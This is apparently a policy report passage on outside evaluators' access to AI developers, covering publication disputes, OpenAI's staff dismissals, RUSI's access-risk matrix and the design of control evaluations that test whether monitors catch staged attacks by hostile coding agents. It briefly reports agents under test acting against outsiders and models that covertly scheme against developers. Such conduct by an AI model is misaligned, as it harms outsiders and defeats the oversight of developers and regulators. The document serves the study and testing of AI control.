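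Accenture can probably supply more people than a non-profit that relies on donations, and it has long experience of keeping clients' secrets. Its business interests do not show that Faculty would soften a report, but readers of a favourable report could not rule that out. This doubt matters because an outside evaluator is meant to give the public a reason to believe claims that the AI company could have made about itself.

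When Anthropic named Faculty in September, it said it was still working out what evaluators could access and how they would report their findings. METR's eleven-week study of Anthropic's research speed was separate from this plan, so its terms are a poor guide to Faculty's.

### The October negotiations over publication

Within weeks of the September pledges, developers and evaluators were arguing about who would control the reports. Reuters, citing two people familiar with the discussions, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that findings would reveal trade secrets, or that evaluators would take proprietary information to rivals. As late as 5 October, the sources said, both companies wanted strict editorial control. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

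Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. For new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides established a working relationship. If Faculty, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, counts as new, Anthropic could refuse to approve Faculty's first report.

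OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. The terms that Apollo and Transluce described in November are consistent with this.

A company can hide more from readers with a right of approval than with a right to redact. If it redacts a paragraph and the evaluator is allowed to say so, readers know that something is missing and roughly what it concerned. A right of approval would let the company block the entire report, and nobody outside would know what it contained. The company may never need to do this, because an evaluator who expects a refusal is likely to write more cautiously.

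METR's recent assessment of whether Claude Opus 5.5 could speed up AI research falls between the two. METR was not paid. Anthropic could review and edit the public summary, which gave it more involvement than redaction would, but METR approved the final text.

Even a narrow right of redaction can lead to disputes, because the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of risk. A company may want to keep the list of actions its monitor checks confidential, since a competitor could copy it and an attacker could study it. But an evaluator would learn from the same list what the monitor misses. CAISI and a developer, for example, could agree in advance on a short result to publish, so that only the explanation could be redacted.

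Existing contracts favour the developers. Reuters saw one that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that without agreed standards, developers have leverage over evaluators' reports because they control the access evaluators need. The earlier review of the Hugging Face breach supports her point, since the reviewers admitted that fear of deterring other developers had influenced their drafting. The White House accord requires independent evaluation but does not explain how it should work.

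### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers around the same time. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* reports that the company said they had violated its protocols for handling such information. Riley (2026) reported the dismissals on 1 October in *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material*.

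The three researchers later said they were worried that OpenAI was retreating from its promise of embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI said it dismissed the three over how they handled information. Both accounts could be true, and neither shows that the researchers were dismissed for their views on evaluators.

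*OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) concludes that, for now, AI developers alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) argues that the dismissals show the risks of self-policing. Koch's organisation helps AI whistleblowers speak out, so he writes from the employees' side.

A company that opens its systems to outsiders needs enforceable confidentiality rules, but evaluators also need its staff to speak frankly. After three colleagues have lost their jobs over sensitive information, an employee may say as little as possible to an assessor, even if OpenAI has approved the conversation. OpenAI could assure staff in writing that they may answer any question within the agreed scope without risking their jobs. This would have little downside for the company and would probably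 make the interviews more useful.

### Whether the access matches the pledge

Critics say the November agreements fall well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the assessors' scopes are very narrow and that only two of them seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read the internal Slack messages where OpenAI staff discuss their work. Korbak called the September pledge an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI was quietly abandoning.

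Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, objected that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate and can set different terms for each of them. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because the partners are credible and nobody forced OpenAI to act, but he thinks it does not meet Altman's commitment. He points out that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention the September pledge.

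Transluce says its access goes beyond what outside evaluators have generally had but is not comparable to employee-level or "employee-like" access, which supports the critics on the main point. Apollo had called for employee-equivalent access in September but accepted less in November. It describes the pilot as an ambitious first step towards broader rights.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and can obtain official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving assessors deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models, chosen for their importance to key safety claims. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement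 with four firms*, this access can include source code, checkpoints and monitoring systems, depending on the assessment.

The lack of a standard explains why the terms are still developing, but it doesn't explain why Altman promised more than OpenAI delivered two months later. OpenAI's case would be stronger if it published a date or a condition for each extension of access. Transluce's follow-up, planned for early 2027, will be an early test of whether access grows.

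A tester could run a good control evaluation with much less than "employee-like" access, provided that the access covered the safeguards from end to end. Testers don't need product plans or most of the company's message history. But if staff discuss alarms on Slack, testers who can't see those conversations may not be able to tell whether anyone responded.

### What a government could use

OpenAI's four assessors do not include AISI or CAISI, although both have worked with the company for years. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI received early access to ChatGPT Agent, which helped it understand the system's architecture, and later red-teamed the released version. ChatGPT Agent was a customer product, whereas embedded evaluators would see internal systems.

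A government body could adopt several of the November terms with little change. Officials could publish a list of the access they requested and the company's answers, as Transluce plans to do. They could accept redactions of confidential details while reserving the right to explain how the redactions affect the findings. They would also benefit from giving the company time to fix a weak monitor before anyone describes it publicly, as long as there is a deadline.

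Company attestation could work better for a government than for a non-profit. Anyone who knowingly and wilfully makes a materially false statement to a US federal agency about a matter within its jurisdiction commits a crime, so an American developer would have strong reason to check its attestation. A British department could ask for a statutory declaration, and knowingly making a false one is also a crime. However, a rule against using unattested remarks should apply only to publication, because officials need to be free to act on an engineer's warning while waiting for the company's lawyers to approve a statement.

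The rules on staff approval would need more change. OpenAI can reject individual members of Transluce's team, but a government should not let the company it is testing choose the testers. Security clearance would address some of the company's concerns because cleared officials have passed background checks. It would not reveal every commercial conflict, so the company could reasonably have a right to object to a named official on stated grounds, but the government would make the final decision. AISI's staff in California would also be foreign officials inside an American company. The White House reportedly asked in September for new models to be withheld from AISI, so a developer might want the US government's agreement before admitting AISI's staff.

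The workspace would also need a different design if officials brought classified attacks, because they could not type these into a company laptop or run them in front of an uncleared escort. The government would need its own approved machine, a secure room on the premises, and cleared company staff to supervise. OpenAI's devices would be adequate for unclassified tests if the company agreed not to inspect the tests before they ran.

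Public-records law makes these devices more complicated for officials than for private assessors. In Britain, an official's notes on an OpenAI laptop might count as information that OpenAI holds on the department's behalf, in which case the department would have to consider them when it received a request. In the United States, the main test is whether the agency created or obtained a record and controls it. Officials must also keep records of their work, which they could not do if the company wiped the laptop at the end of the visit. An agreement would need to specify which notes belong to the government, who stores them and for how long. It would also need to require the company to mark its trade secrets so that officials can identify them when a request arrives.

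Under OpenAI's terms, the full results go to a committee of its foundation's board. A government would need the full results itself, including those on internal-only models, even if it agreed to keep them out of the public report. It would also have to decide which other agencies could read them. CAISI shares findings with security agencies through its TRAINS taskforce, and a developer would want to know before the visit whether regulators could see them too. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating AI developers, and California sued OpenAI around the time it announced the four agreements. A company facing an investigation or lawsuit may show officials as little as possible if what they learn could be used in a prosecution.

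The agreement could name the agencies that will receive findings and limit the use of those findings to safety and security. The government could also promise not to pass on routine weaknesses for use in enforcement, which would cover most of what a control evaluation is likely to find. No government could extend that promise to evidence of a serious crime or an immediate danger.

Cost also limits which of these arrangements a government could copy. At the Hugging Face reviewers' rate of use, OpenAI's models would cost about $2 million for a six-week assessment (30 working days), or a fifth of CAISI's annual budget. OpenAI pays for Transluce's computing. A government could accept the same help, but the company could then limit a test by limiting the computing it provides. The agreement should therefore guarantee a fixed amount of computing before the work begins.

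## Proposed standards for secure access

Outside evaluators have negotiated their terms separately, so even two teams working at OpenAI in the same summer had different rights to report their findings. Common terms would reduce that negotiation, as Charnock and colleagues point out, and make tests easier to compare. Security researchers, academics, evaluators and developers have all proposed standards. Most of these cover access to a model, but a control evaluation also needs access to the company that runs it.

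### RUSI's map of the risks

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, studied what could go wrong when AI developers give outsiders access to their systems. Its paper, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), draws on three online workshops held between October and December 2025 and on separate consultations. These involved 39 experts in all, including people from AI developers, evaluators, governments and cybersecurity firms. Google supported the project, though the views are the authors' own.

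The authors think that developers restrict access partly because nobody has mapped the risks properly. They divide them into seven categories:

- model theft, which includes copying the weights and training an imitation on the model's answers
- capability reconstruction, or learning enough about how a company built a model to build a similar one
- model manipulation, which changes the model itself and so affects everyone who uses it
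- safety bypass, which gets a model to ignore its safeguards without changing it
- accidental exposure of sensitive material
- credential compromise, such as the theft of an evaluator's password
- access persistence, where an evaluator's access stays open after the work has ended.

An eighth heading, weaponisation, covers the harm that someone could then do with the model.

A matrix compares these risks with the types of access an evaluator might receive. The report's summary lists six types and its main text lists seven, while the matrix has eight rows because it separates training data from evaluation results. Most cells rate how much the access would help an attack. "High" means the access is a primary means of attack, and the attack would be much harder without it. "Medium" means the access helps considerably, and "low" means its contribution is limited or indirect.

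A rating therefore measures how much the access contributes to a threat, not how likely the attack is or how much damage it would do, so two "high" ratings can stand for very different losses. The paper presents the ratings as indicative, with the expectation that others will revise them.

One row of the matrix, for example, covers access to computing infrastructure, meaning the servers, hardware and networks that run a model. Testers who run a hostile agent on a company's own systems would need some of this access.

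| Risk | Rating for infrastructure access | Examples of proposed controls |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Medium | Hardware enclaves, environments that block exports, session logs |
| Capability reconstruction | Low | Access limited to the agreed task |
| Model manipulation | Medium | No separate entry |
| Safety bypass | Low | Time-limited red-teaming, agreed rules on disclosure |
| Weaponisation | Medium | Vetting of evaluators, tiers of access |
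| Accidental exposure | Medium | Tools that detect data leaks, security training |
| Credential compromise | High | Multifactor authentication, hardware security keys |
| Access persistence | High | Credentials that expire automatically, checks when a tester leaves |

Infrastructure credentials are rated high because attackers prize them, and persistent access is rated high because it is the hardest kind to detect and revoke. The controls for both are routine in cybersecurity. A company could give visiting testers hardware keys and accounts that expire on the last day of the visit, then check a week later that none of them still work. The theft of METR's key in March 2026 shows that the risk is real.

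Hurel and colleagues list the controls by risk rather than by type of access, so a developer has to decide how strictly to apply each one. The list has no entry for model manipulation, even though they consider the ability to modify a model's internals the riskiest type of access. One control they list under safety bypass, fine-tuning in a sandbox, would cover part of this gap.

A red team that trains a hostile version of a model needs this access. The company could have the team work on a separate copy of the model, isolate that copy from the systems that serve staff and customers, and delete it after the test.

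The matrix is more useful for discussing one threat at a time than for ranking types of access. The paper describes ordinary querying as one of the two least risky types overall, yet its row has a "high" for safety bypass. The row for configuration, which includes a model's standing instructions, has no "high" ratings.

### What the RUSI framework leaves out

Hurel and colleagues assign every technical control to the developer and make the contractual controls, and nearly all the procedural ones, a joint responsibility. This division suits on-site testing, where the developer runs the machines. If a government held the model on its own computers, it would have to take over most of the technical controls.

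The seven categories are also mainly about protecting the developer. None covers the risk that a developer sees an evaluator's secret tests.

The project considered only evaluation companies and independent researchers, and explicitly excluded government regulators and law enforcement. AISI and CAISI fall into neither group. Much of the framework would still apply to them, since an official's stolen password is as useful to a thief as anyone else's. But a government would have to add terms for classified tests, public-records requests and sharing findings with other agencies.

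A more serious omission for control evaluations is the agent itself. The paper acknowledges that a model may misbehave without any outside attacker, but it covers only risks that people cause or amplify. It was published in May 2026, and in July agents under test at OpenAI and AISI acted against outsiders without any thief or careless visitor being involved. The security plan for a control evaluation needs to treat the agent as a possible intruder and set separate limits on its credentials and network access.

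Under the proposal, developers and evaluators would share information about incidents and use it to refine the matrix. The July incidents would be a good place to start.

### Three levels of model access

For the depth of access, RUSI borrowed a scale that Charnock and colleagues had proposed in January 2026. They designed it for tests of dangerous capabilities. It combines what evaluators can do with a model and what the company tells them about it:

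- **AL1** is black-box access with minimal information. Evaluators question the model and read its answers, and the company gives them a basic list of its safeguards. The authors suggest it for minor updates and models that pose little risk.
- **AL2** is grey-box access with substantial information. Evaluators may be able to fine-tune the model on their own data and see some of its internal signals. The company might also disclose how its monitors are designed and how suspicious something must look before they react. This level suits a model with significantly greater capabilities.
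- **AL3** is white-box access with comprehensive information. Evaluators can examine and change the model's internal signals and test its safety filters directly. They may also receive full reports of the company's internal tests. This level suits a step change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the result.

The security measures become stricter as access deepens. Black-box testing leaves the model on the developer's servers, so the developer can maintain strong security. With grey-box access, some of the numbers a model returns can reveal details of its design, and an evaluator's notes on weak safeguards could help an attacker. Charnock and colleagues recommend giving each evaluator only the access the work requires and keeping a record of who opened which files.

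White-box access carries the greatest risk. One proposal is to provide it through an API or have evaluators work on site. Evaluators would see the most sensitive details of safeguards only under monitored conditions and for a limited time. A company could also restrict its most hazardous documents to evaluators with strong security of their own.

Users of the scale already disagree about where a model's raw reasoning belongs, although the scale is meant to give everyone the same vocabulary. Charnock and colleagues list it as a form of black-box access, while the RUSI report places it at AL2. Many monitors work by reading that reasoning, so a government that accepted an offer of "AL1" would need to ask whether the reasoning was included.

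### What the EU Code asks for

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. According to Hurel and colleagues, the code commits signatories to giving independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources". Where appropriate, this includes access to a model's internals and to versions without safeguards.

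The Code does not specify how much access is appropriate. Charnock and colleagues report that the standard may be "best practice", "the state of the art" or something more innovative. They interpret these as corresponding to AL1, AL2 and AL3, respectively, and expect the standards to change.

On this reading, "best practice" is the least demanding of the three. A company could meet it with black-box access as long as that remained the industry norm. The standard would rise if leading developers began giving evaluators more access, so the first companies to open their monitors to testers could change what other companies would have to do to meet the Code.

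The Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, whereas outside evaluators had only one week with Claude Sonnet 4. Twenty business days, or four calendar weeks, is just enough time for 3,000 two-hour trials if the team has prepared everything beforehand.

Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change during those four weeks, leaving evaluators with a version too different from the one the company releases. This is less of a problem for a control evaluation of a company's internal agents, because testers can begin when employees start using a model and don't have to schedule their work around a release date.

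Another standard, AEF-1 (2025), requires "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated", as quoted by Charnock and colleagues. This suits control evaluations well because it ties access to the purpose of the test. Testers assessing whether a company would catch a hostile agent could argue that they need access to the company's monitors, but they and the company would still have to agree on how much access was sufficient.

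### Which requirements fit the scale

The three levels can supply some of what a control evaluation requires, but even AL3 leaves out a good deal.

| Requirement | Level that helps | What the scale does not supply |
|---|---|---|
| Model version in use | AL1 | Proof that the company's own agents run on that version |
| Real safeguards | AL2 for a description; AL3 for direct tests of safety filters | The monitors as they run each day, and the people who answer alarms |
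| Realistic code, tools and permissions | AL3 for the design of the agent's software | The company's codebase and internal systems |
| Worst-case behaviour | AL1 for a version without refusals; AL2 for fine-tuning | Permission to stage attacks inside the company |
| Runs and transcripts | AL1 or AL2 for raw reasoning | Enough time and computing, and the internal monitor's verdicts |
| Containment | None | Security at whichever organisation hosts the test |
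| Freedom to report | None | A contractual right to publish |

The scale does not cover containment or reporting at all. It also omits the most important parts of the safeguards and the working environment, because these belong to the developer's organisation rather than the model. Apollo Research gives two examples of questions about an organisation: whether a company's monitors cover every use of its models, and how the company responds when a model behaves worryingly.

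A government that asked only for AL3 might therefore receive training data it didn't need and have no contact with the staff who handle alarms. It would do better to ask for AL2 access to the model, comprehensive information about the safeguards, and access to a separate list of people and systems. Charnock and colleagues intend their categories as a menu, so a mixed request is consistent with their approach.

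There is still a case for giving testers white-box access to the model. A summary in Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* argues that governments and other evaluators need it because a model can recognise a test without writing that down. In a control evaluation, such access could help show whether the red team's agent was making a serious attempt, but it could not make up for a missing monitor. A developer reluctant to give outsiders this access could run the check itself while the testers watched.

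### What evaluators and developers want

Evaluators and developers have also published terms of their own, which deal more directly with people, money and reports.

Apollo Research asks for evaluators to have roughly the same access as an employee. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*, published on 30 September 2026, proposes organising each assessment around the developer's own safety claims, which the evaluators try to verify or disprove. The principles deal specifically with models that covertly work against their developers, and Apollo calls the document a minimal starting point.

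Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out the four claims behind Apollo's current work at OpenAI, and argues that a developer must be able to make all four with confidence to continue safely. A company could establish all four and still not know whether its staff would respond to an alarm at three in the morning in time to stop the agent, so a government adopting Apollo's design should add a fifth claim about the response.

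The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, is more cautious about when outsiders should be involved. Its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) says outside assessments may help in "appropriate contexts". It divides a developer's own risk assessment into two stages, one for a model's capabilities and one for the measures that reduce its risks, and says outsiders can support both. A control evaluation would belong in the second stage. But if the developer alone decides when an outside test is appropriate, it can exclude the safeguards it is least sure of from outside testing.

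METR proposed terms in October for assessing developers' controls. According to Tom's Guide, its approach to incidents also covers employee interviews, transcripts and the training conditions that may have encouraged the behaviour. Interviews are equally valuable in a control evaluation because a monitor's records may show that someone closed an alarm but not why. OpenAI's signed agreements allow some interviews but restrict what Apollo can publish from them.

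Charnock and colleagues suggest that a company giving evaluators its internal test reports could remove sensitive information only if it is not core to the results. The same rule would also work for public reports. Anthropic's redactions to METR's study of the company's research speed would have been hard to reconcile with this rule. If the core evidence is too sensitive to publish, the evaluator at least needs to be able to say so. Apollo Research calls this right "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of its agreement with OpenAI.

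The evaluators' open letter would bar an evaluator from doing other significant business with the developer it assesses. Apollo Research bars any individual considered to have a financial interest in a company from taking part in evaluating it. A common standard would need both rules, because an evaluation firm could exclude every employee who owned a developer's shares and still depend on that developer for half its income.

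Neither rule covers who should pay for the work. Anthropic, which is funding Accenture's evaluation, acknowledges that standards for funding do not yet exist. Drafting standards raises a milder version of the same problem, because Google supported the RUSI project and would have to follow any rules that came out of it. The framework is still worth considering, but a government should be wary of adopting a list of risks that covers the developer's secrets much more fully than the evaluator's.

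Apollo wants assessments to end in public reports. OpenAI's principles give developers time to fix problems before publication, and Hurel and colleagues propose that evaluators report certain dangerous capabilities to the developer within a fixed number of hours of finding them. These terms are compatible if the developer also has a deadline for fixing problems. For example, a contract could let testers publish a general finding after 90 days even if the company has not repaired its monitor.

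Publishing the findings may still change little inside the company. Apollo warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on development decisions. A company could commit to acting on the results before a control evaluation begins, for instance by agreeing to reduce its agents' permissions if the monitor misses more than a stated share of the staged attacks.

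### Whether access produces sound evidence

The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, objected in September 2026 that access does not by itself produce sound evidence. Testers can have every system they asked for and still stage unrealistic attacks, run too few trials or misread the results, as some of the Hugging Face reviewers' AI assistants did. Charnock and colleagues similarly observe that extra information is worth little to evaluators who have no time to use it.

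The best reason not to take the objection too far is that evaluators often need access to find out whether their evidence is sound. A model's raw reasoning can show whether it failed at a task or declined to try. Some of its internal numbers let evaluators reach a reliable estimate with fewer runs, and a longer test period lets them repeat an experiment that went wrong.

Better reporting would answer another part of the objection. OpenAI says the most useful reports state what claim a test was designed to examine and what evidence shows that the result is valid. It distinguishes claims about what a model can do, how well safeguards perform and how models compare. A control evaluation tests how well safeguards perform, so a report on one should not use the results to rank two companies' models unless both were tested under equivalent conditions.

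Governments would need to follow such rules too. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), proposes reporting principles for developers, private evaluators, researchers and government agencies. The principles are meant to help readers interpret results and compare them across organisations. CAISI keeps most of its results confidential, but it could still follow common principles in the reports it gives to developers and other agencies.

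Apollo's approach of starting from a claim can help match the access testers get to the evidence they need. Suppose a company claims that its monitor flags at least 99% of attempts by its coding agents to send source code outside the company. About 300 staged attempts without a miss would support that claim at 95% confidence, provided the attempts were independent and representative. The testers would need the agents' current model, the monitor with its everyday settings and a realistic copy of the agents' working environment. They would have no obvious need for the model's training data.

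They would also have to check the transcripts to show that the test was valid. Running the monitor on a set of ordinary tasks would show how often it raised false alarms. This matters because a monitor that flagged everything would pass the first test perfectly.

If the company also claimed that its staff would stop the agent within ten minutes, the testers would need the usual reviewers to work their usual shifts without knowing when the attempts would come. A company that refused to allow this could still have its monitor tested, but it would have to drop the claim about its staff.
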